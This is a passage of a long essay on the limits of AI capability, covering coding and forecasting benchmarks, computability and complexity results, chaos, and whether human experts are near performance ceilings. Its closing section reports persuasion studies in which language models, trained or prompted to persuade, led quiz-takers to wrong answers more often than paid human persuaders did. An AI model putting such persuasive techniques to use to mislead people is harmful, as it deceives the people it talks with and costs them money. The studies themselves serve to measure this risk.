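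The results of the exam of easy questions give people little reason to rely on a model to say when it is unsure. When they failed a question, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers for hedging, so hedging may not be a useful warning, because the models might hedge just as often when they are right.

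### Whole pieces of work

Real jobs come with standards that nobody has written down in full. FrontierCode tests whether AI can meet such standards in software by assessing whether a project's maintainer would accept its change, not just whether the code runs. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 leading developers built the first version from open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone from a copy of the project and a description of one problem. The graders then run tests that the agent has not seen and apply the maintainer's list of criteria, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and local conventions.

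Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, released in October 2026, the best result in the comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The developers picked hard problems, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do only half of all programming. Human contributors also usually get comments from the maintainer and a chance to revise, whereas the agent works alone. Still, a project that accepted everything the best model wrote would accept a lot of work that its maintainer would have rejected.

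Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes in everyday work still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (2026) in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and says that some parts are becoming automatic while "humans remain involved". Compared with the 75% of new code that AI writes, the 88% figure suggests that AI has taken over writing code much faster than steering the work. The 88% figure probably overstates how often the work would have failed without help, because a developer who nudges an agent towards a preferred design has steered it, even if the agent's own design would have been good enough.

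Office work gives a similar result. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined tasks like data analysis and worse where they had to pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1, for example, crammed too much into its charts even after seeing many of Epoch's. Meeting 65% of the criteria can also save much less than 65% of the labour, since somebody has to find the errors.

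Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task from a test once machines master it, machines will always fall short on the tasks that remain, however much work they have taken over.

The tests provide the least evidence about whether AI can keep track of a situation for months. ORGWorld comes closest, with simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. A new employee who failed three days in ten would not keep the job. But the scores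 vary so widely that the models are probably not all held back by the same barrier. Working for months poses a different problem, because an agent with fixed parameters has to keep what it learns in written notes and find it again when it matters.

### Choosing what to do

The models look weakest at deciding what is worth doing. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of them useful. The staff are demanding judges, since they design such tests for a living, but that is still a poor result. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Epoch study's findings were milder, with models able to suggest promising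 directions for research but struggling to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

Newsroom America points to a likely cause: reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, so it is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as with the choice of a research direction. A programmer's mistake may show up in a second, but it can take two years to learn that a project was badly chosen. METR (2026) found the same contrast in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

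Physical work is another gap, though the evidence is thinner. Mollick thinks Fable almost meets a definition of AGI that leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. The exam of easy questions used still pictures, but its results are discouraging for robots that would have to find their way around a kitchen. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55% to 98%, but on vision only from 67% to 70%, so robots may need better vision more than they need more reasoning. Physical skills matter little in jobs like a mathematician's, so the physical part of step 2 covers fewer jobs than the rest of it.

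### From "needs a handler now" to "will always need one"

On this evidence, the argument is broadly right about most jobs in December 2026, but it is wrong to suggest that machines only match people on restricted tasks, since they are far ahead on some of them. The argument also does not show that AI will always need handlers, though people who accept it often conclude this. Step 3 describes only particular systems that engineers have built so far, not every system that anyone could ever build.

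Every system so far has needed a handler, and a defender of the claim might infer that the next one will too. But machines have also taken over one handler's job after another, so anyone who extrapolates from the past should expect them to take over more. An optimist still can't conclude from this trend that machines will take over all of these jobs, because the list could keep getting shorter without ever becoming empty, and progress might stall before it does.

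The argument needs the further premise that the work requires some job that people can do but no machine could, however it was built, to justify "always". There are several candidates for such a job.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that people and their surroundings never settle into a stable pattern from which a model could learn. But people also have only the past to learn from, and they cope with a changing world well enough to serve as handlers. Unless Landgrebe and Smith can explain how people do this and why no machine could, their claim is about the limits of current training methods.

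Similarly, the lack of automatic checks for good judgment does not show that machines can't learn it. People learn it from slow, vague and sparse feedback, so learning from such feedback is possible, though it may be very hard to build a machine that does it.

A safer candidate is that only people can say what people want. As long as machines work for people, someone will have to tell them the goal or object to the result. But in this sense, anyone who hires an architect is a handler. The claim would still hold if a machine outdid every living expert, so it can't show that AI will stay confined to restricted tasks.

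The law could also require a person to approve certain decisions and answer for them, however capable machines become. Such a rule would keep handlers in their jobs even if they no longer had anything to correct.

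## Questions that no intelligence can answer

Mathematicians have proved that some tasks are impossible for every machine. These proofs put ceilings on particular abilities, and some of those ceilings matter much more in practice than others. The proofs don't guarantee permanent work for human handlers, because as far as anyone knows people can't do the tasks either.

### Programs that never stop

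Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly in every case.

The proof is short. Suppose somebody has written a program, H, that solves the problem. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input and follows three steps:

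1. Use H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is yes, loop forever.
3. If H's answer is no, stop.

No program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If such a predictor H existed, we could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist, however fast or clever it is.

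H would have been very useful. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so H could settle the conjecture without doing any number theory. The halting problem also stops anyone from building AIXI. A variation on the proof rules out a general test for almost any other fact about what programs do, such as whether they will ever delete a file.

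The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, though. A method that gives no answer for some programs could still be right about every program anyone cares about. Programmers often prove that a particular program halts, and they can write new programs in a style that makes the proof easy.

### Truths without proofs

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem applies to any set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a set never leads to a contradiction, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it.

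A version of this follows from the halting problem. Suppose some axioms never led to a false theorem and settled, for every program, whether it halts. A computer could then search all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled whether a given program halts. That would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do, so no such axioms exist. The missing proofs all concern programs that run forever, because one can prove that a program halts by running it to the end. Adding an axiom can fill one gap, but others always remain.

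Gödel's unprovable statement is guaranteed to be true only if the axioms are consistent, and people have no special way of knowing whether a complicated set of axioms is consistent. A machine can also work out that *if* the axioms are consistent, the statement is true. These points weaken the argument, best known from the physicist Roger Penrose, that minds must exceed machines because a person can see that the statement is true. As Genewein and colleagues mention, Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. If he is right, there might be a job that only people can do. But if a computer could simulate human thought, both theorems limit people exactly as they limit machines.

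### Answers that are quick to check

Many problems that computers can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. By convention, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an efficient method can answer. The class NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

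The standard example is 3-SAT. Imagine a panel of switches and a list of rules, each met by any one of three conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". The problem is whether any setting of the switches meets every rule. Checking one setting is easy, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 100 switches have about 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion billion settings per second would need 40,000 years to try them all.

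An efficient method for 3-SAT would yield an efficient method for every other problem in NP, including finding a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short proof. Problems with this property are called "NP-hard". Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution.

### Perfect chess and excellent chess

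Chess has very roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about three billion billion years to check them all. No theorem rules out a short rule for perfect play, like those that exist for some simpler games, but nobody has found one and few people expect to. For chess on an *n* × *n* board with more pieces to match, mathematicians have proved that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with *n*, whether or not P equals NP.

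Playing excellent chess takes far less computation, and a program on a phone can beat any grandmaster. With 35 legal moves per turn, looking five moves ahead for each side means considering 35¹⁰ lines of play, or nearly three million billion. But once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. If it also considers the most promising moves first, it can get the same answer from about 100 million lines. It then estimates who is winning at the end of each line, so it doesn't have to continue to checkmate. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and almost everywhere else outside toy problems, and that the breakthroughs come from searching more cleverly.

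They list P versus NP among the limits on superintelligence, but point out that such limits often concern only the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. A worst-case limit applies to the hardest examples of each size, which may be nothing like the ones people need to solve. One famous NP-hard problem is finding the shortest route through *n* cities. The best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists. Yet in 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. They could do so because the problem had structure that a worst case might lack.

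Worst cases matter more when an opponent, such as a codemaker, chooses the problem. Even then, a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee secure codes, because the hard cases might be too rare for the codemaker to find.

### Limits on good-enough answers

A nearly perfect answer is usually good enough, so a limit on how closely a problem can be approximated would matter more in practice than a limit on solving it perfectly. The clearest example is Max-Cut. Suppose a manager knows which pairs of people in a group dislike each other and wants to split the group into two teams, separating as many of those pairs as possible. Finding the best split is NP-hard, but assigning each person to a team by coin toss separates half of those pairs on average.

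In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. It represents each person as an arrow from the centre of a sphere, which can have as many dimensions as there are people, and efficiently arranges the arrows so that enemies point as far apart as possible. A pair of enemies whose arrows form an angle θ adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the arrangement's score. The highest score is at least the number of pairs that the best division separates, because one can represent any division by pointing the two teams' arrows in opposite directions. The method then slices the sphere in half at random through its centre, and the arrows on each side form a team. The slice separates a pair with probability θ/π. The method's guarantee is the smallest possible ratio of these two quantities:

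$$\min_{0<\theta\le\pi}\ \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2}\approx 0.878$$

On average, the method separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division, and a refinement removes the randomness. If three people all dislike one another, their arrows point 120 degrees apart and any slice separates two of the three pairs, which is the best possible.

For three decades nobody knew whether an efficient method could guarantee more. The best proof that approximation is hard ruled out only guarantees above 16/17, or about 0.941, as *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) describes. Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture implied that 0.878 was the true limit. It concerns "unique games", in which every point in a network needs a label from a fixed list, and the label at one end of a link determines the correct label at the other. If some labelling satisfies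 every link, it is easy to find by labelling one point, following the links outwards, and starting again with a different label if the labels clash. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few links have to fail. Given a long enough list of labels, it would be NP-hard to tell a network in which some labelling satisfies 99% of the links from one in which no labelling satisfies more than 1%, and the same would hold for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

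An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in 2026, and the company released the proof that October. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the release included a version certified by the Lean proof checker. He also quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the released papers, includes a separate proof of the Max-Cut limit that does not use the conjecture.

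So unless P equals NP, no machine, however intelligent, can efficiently guarantee more than about 0.878 of the optimum for Max-Cut. Goemans and Williamson's program reached that ceiling in 1995. But a guarantee has to cover even the most awkward networks, and a more intelligent system could still find better divisions of the networks people actually have.

NP-hard problems also vary enormously in how closely efficient methods can approximate the best answer. Fei and colleagues studied networks whose points can be coloured with only three colours so that no two linked points match. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee to colour every such network with any fixed number of colours, even a million. The mathematical ideas were their own, but they rushed to publish after Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on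 ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). At the other extreme, efficient methods can find a route through cities on a flat map that is within 1% of the shortest, or within any other percentage one chooses.

### An assumed limit that moved

The results on the halting problem, incompleteness and the time needed for perfect chess on ever larger boards are unconditional theorems. The limits for Max-Cut and colouring are also theorems, but they assume that P and NP differ. To find out how much time hard problems take, researchers have often assumed more than that. Their favourite assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT with *n* switches needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. Adding a certain fixed number of switches would then always double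 this minimum.

The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-made algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where the *O* allows for a constant multiple. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so it eventually drops below *cn* however small *c* is.

Hundreds of published limits relied on the hypothesis, but most have survived with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) derives slightly weaker versions of many of them from a more cautious assumption that dates from 1990. For instance, where the old hypothesis implied an exponent of about √*n*, the new version still rules out an exponent of *n*<sup>0.49</sup>. Computational Complexity explains that the new algorithm also doesn't speed up the search for the shortest route, because translating that problem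 into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The algorithms have no practical use either. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with Claude, improves Anthropic's version and estimates how large a formula must be before the improved version overtakes the best existing methods. Even with only one clause per variable, the formula would need about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, a number with 127 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Majdoddin argues that tuning would not close the gap and that a usable algorithm would need a different kind of construction.

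Still, a limit that experts had relied on for 27 years turned out not to exist, and it could be refuted with an argument short enough for people to follow. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that within a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an 18-page proof, after using ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem. A limit inferred from the failure to find a faster method partly reflects how well people have searched. The belief that P and NP differ also rests partly on such failures, but overturning it would take a far greater speed-up than the one AI found. For unique games, AI confirmed a limit that many experts had doubted.

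### Chaos and the cost of foresight

A chess player can see the whole board, but a weather forecaster has to rely on measurements, which are never exact. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. Small errors in that knowledge would hardly matter if they stayed small.

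In a chaotic system they don't. Two copies that start out almost identical drift apart exponentially, until they resemble each other no more than two states picked at random. If the initial error is δ₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly

$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. It measures how fast errors grow, and it is positive when a system is chaotic. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

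$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day and a half, and the forecast is worthless once the error reaches 10 degrees. Then λ is 0.46 per day and the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments ten times as precise would extend it to 15 days, and instruments a hundred times as precise to 20. Each tenfold gain in precision adds five days, so a forecast for a year ahead would need about 71 tenfold gains. Long before then, the necessary precision would be finer than the random jostling of the air's molecules. In the real atmosphere, each gain in precision adds less time than the one before, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

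A better mind could improve the equations or design better instruments, but it could not infer information missing from the measurements. Even with unlimited computing power, a machine would therefore predict some things poorly, so it could not be far better than people at predicting them. The same limit may apply to predicting people. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to change a person's decisions. If it does, manipulating someone over a long period would be harder for a machine.

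Some forecasts are still possible in a chaotic system. Nobody can predict the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Even averages can become unpredictable if the system's general pattern of behaviour also changes chaotically.

A stronger objection is that an agent often doesn't need to predict a system to control it. A person can balance a broom on one hand without knowing which way it would fall. If the example were about the temperature of a room with a heater and cooler, an agent could measure it to within 0.1 degrees and correct it every day and a half. The error would only double between corrections, so the temperature would stay within about 0.2 degrees of the target indefinitely. Sensitivity to small changes even helps, because small pushes can have large effects.

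Such control requires constant access to the system and time to react. If the agent loses contact, the system soon drifts off course. The agent also cannot choose a push today to produce a particular storm next month, because that choice would require the same impossible forecast. Opponents can also counter its pushes or deliberately act at random.

Often the best solution is to change the system so that the unpredictable part matters less. A skilled pinball player can't say where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but can catch it on a flipper and take an easy shot. Two farmers may know equally little about next summer's rain, but the one with a reservoir will lose less in a drought. Similarly, a superintelligence might forecast the rain no better than people do and still be far better at growing food.

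## Whether human experts are already near the limit on most tasks

Chess programs overtook people and kept improving, but no machine, however intelligent, could forecast next July's storms. How far AI can outdo people in other work depends on whether that work is more like chess or more like long-range weather forecasting. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they think there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which, as in chess, human limitations matter so much that AI can far outperform people. In many other tasks, they argue, chance makes some error unavoidable, and people already make little more than that minimum.

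### Chess, writing and medical research

In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan lists three types of limits on human ability: computational (e.g. chess), intrinsic (e.g. writing) and knowledge (e.g. medical research). The slides don't explain the list, but the essay suggests how to interpret it.

A chess player falls short only because working out the consequences of each move takes too much calculation, and a machine can calculate more.

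In writing, the limit seems to come from the task. Once a letter of condolence is clear, sincere and right for its reader, a cleverer writer has little left to improve. This is the hardest of the three limits to check, because nobody can measure how good a piece of writing could be. A Londoner in the 1570s, before Marlowe and Shakespeare wrote their plays, might also have thought drama was near its limit.

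Medical research needs experiments to find facts that nobody has yet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to stop AI developers from rapidly scaling up experiments on people, and think societies should. Such a restriction would slow an AI down, but it doesn't show that human researchers are near the limit. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a researcher who chose better drugs to test could make much faster progress with the same number of trials.

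Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could prove their thesis wrong if they fail. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience or poor calibration. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if, for example, only 80% of the events she calls 90% likely happen. If AI outperformed people only because it lacked these weaknesses, supporters and critics of the thesis could still disagree about whether the prediction had failed.

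### What irreducible error is

Irreducible error is the error that remains when a predictor makes perfect use of the information available to it. Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

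Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the forecaster says 70%. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

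The term (*q* − *p*)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *q* = *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the floor, the lowest average score possible with the same information. In the example, the forecaster who says 60% is only 0.01 above the floor, so even a perfect reasoner could barely beat her. If most questions are like this, Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 70% is the best estimate anyone could make from the newspapers of the chance that a minister will resign by the end of the month. An aide who has seen the minister's diary would raise the estimate to 90% in half of such cases and lower it to 50% in the other half. The aide's floor is 0.09 in the first half and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.17. A minister who has already signed the resignation letter has a floor of about zero.

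Extra information can never raise the floor on average. Allan Murphy's 1973 formula, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to analyse AI forecasts, expresses this by splitting the Brier score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty is the score from always giving the overall frequency, here 0.21. Reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, which would be 0.01 for someone who always said 60%. Resolution is a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, which is 0.04 with the diary.

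A machine could therefore beat an expert either by reasoning better from the same evidence or by having more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting only if both advantages are small. The second is harder to rule out, because no human forecaster can read every local newspaper and company filing in every language before answering a question, and a machine might. But some important information, such as a general's plan for a coup, won't appear in any of those sources, and chaos can limit even a very well-informed forecast.

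### How much the data contain

In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith describes intelligence as the ability to extract information from data, and points out that even an infinitely advanced model could extract no more than the data contain. He suspects that humans are already close to the maximum at a few things they specialise in, such as finding patterns in sparse data and using them to form judgments. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would probably sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when choosing where to have lunch. Smith thinks AI will surpass Tao at mathematics but may never be much better than a thoughtful person at picking a restaurant.

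The premise is sound, but it limits machines only to what the data contain, which may be more than people have found so far. Smith himself suggests that the gap may be large. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules to explain how people communicate, with little success, and then language models learned to communicate from examples. He proposes that other subjects, such as economics and turbulent air, may obey "cloud laws", regularities that are real and useful but too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. If he is right about those subjects, human experts in them are far from the limit, even though their progress seems to have stalled.

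A person choosing lunch also has information the machine lacks, such as how hungry he is and what he ate yesterday. That alone might keep the machine from choosing better than he does, and its choices would improve if he told it.

### Why the limit would be at the human level

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very quickly, agrees that irreducible error exists, but argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that nothing places the limit at the human level. There is no single human level, because the best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. There is also no reason evolution would have given people the best possible Brier scores.

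The reply also uses the history of forecasting. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study the accuracy of political forecasts, and his research eventually identified "superforecasters", a small group who consistently did better than the rest. Later, websites such as Metaculus improved how forecasts from many people are combined. Someone looking for the limit of human forecasting would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020, just as Narayanan and Kapoor now choose teams with simple tools.

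This shows that the current record is a poor guide to the limit, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, but only by hundredths of a second. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room "may not be very much".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander, who works with the AI Futures Project, tries to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% smaller for box-office revenue. Reeves takes this as a sign that most of the remaining error can't be eliminated.

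Alexander replies that the percentages look small partly because sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep results uncertain. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than that of always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where many questions concern politics and world affairs, professional forecasters are 0.13 better than that baseline. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection and repeated their analysis for games between winning and losing teams, which are easier to predict. The markets' advantage over a model that used the teams' records was still small.

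Alexander then makes three rough guesses at how good a forecaster could be, by analogy with past improvements in forecasting and chess. He imagines events to which a market of strong human forecasters gives a 50% chance. For those that happen, he guesses that the best possible AI would have given an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. A well-calibrated AI would average 54% if it could sort the events into two equal piles and give 64% to one and 36% to the other. Its Brier score would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. An average of 62% corresponds to piles of roughly 75% and 25%, and a Brier score of 0.19.

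Those would be valuable improvements for an insurer or a foreign ministry, though much smaller than the gap in chess. The analogies are loose, and Alexander says his arithmetic relied increasingly on AI. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. A team called Samotsvety seems to beat professionals, which is a better reason to doubt that professionals are at the limit, although the evidence comes from the team's own account of its record.

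### Forecasting contests

AI forecasters improved quickly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and people, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest. ForecastBench uses two types of question. Computers generate "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market" questions come from prediction sites and more often need judgment about one-off events.

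The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. Its overall accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. On market questions, it was the first AI to rank above their median forecast.

The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of questions the superforecasters never saw. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions reward access to data and that, with new AI entries every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions hardly test judgment, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment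 sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but these are fair criticisms.

On market questions, ForecastBench shows AI entrants the current market price, and *The Copier Line* calculates the score of an entrant that repeats it. That score is 70.9 on an index where 50 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, so most AI entries would have scored higher by copying the price. The superforecasters' median was 4.7 points above the copier's score and Cassi's best entry was 5.7 points above it, so the best AI system found about as much information beyond the price as the best people did.

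Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament of January to April 2026. The organisers used 198 questions to rank 173 AI forecasters, or "bots", and formed a team from the top ten. They then compared this team with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the human forecasts. For a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

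$$100\,\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{professional team's probability}}$$

and if the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 70% and the event happens, the bots score −15. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season so far, including the one whose results came out on 1 December.

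| Season | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave the actual outcome, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

(The right-hand column converts each score into a ratio of probabilities, using a geometric average.)

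The professionals' lead in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, though, nine of the ten still beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring cup and an AI came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AIs held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in late August, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with the company whose AI came third in spring.

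So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held. In the spring data, even at the end of the 95% confidence interval most favourable to the bots, they would have given the actual outcomes only about 2.4% more probability than the professionals did. But we would also expect a tie if AI were on its way past people. AI should level off about here if people are near the limit, and otherwise be clearly ahead within a year or two.

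A tie could also mean that people and bots share weaknesses. The bots read much the same news as the professionals and learned to reason from human writing, so both may overlook the same evidence. Nearly all the questions also concern the next few months, so the contests are a poor guide to whether a machine could foresee the effects of a new tax over ten years.

### Persuasion

A test of the second prediction must make people lose something real if they give in, and most persuasion experiments don't. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* on these grounds. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without any manipulation.

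The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also tested opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual had less effect. Packing the conversation with information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The gains suggest that ordinary chatbots were well short of the limit. However, the experiments did not compare the models with skilled human persuaders, and participants could agree with a chatbot about a policy without giving anything up.

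*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the prediction. About 1,200 Americans took an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Some of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant with a cash incentive to succeed. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it about 46% of the time with the AI and 35% with a human, which reduced their earnings.

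This result favours the AI Futures Project's side, and the model is now two generations out of date. But the result does not refute the prediction, which was about trained humans, because the human persuaders were ordinary participants. A professional fraudster might have done much better. The quiz-takers also didn't knowingly act against their interests. They believed the wrong answer was right, and they had little reason to be suspicious on a trivia question. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is harder, because they have more at stake, more time to think and friends who may intervene.

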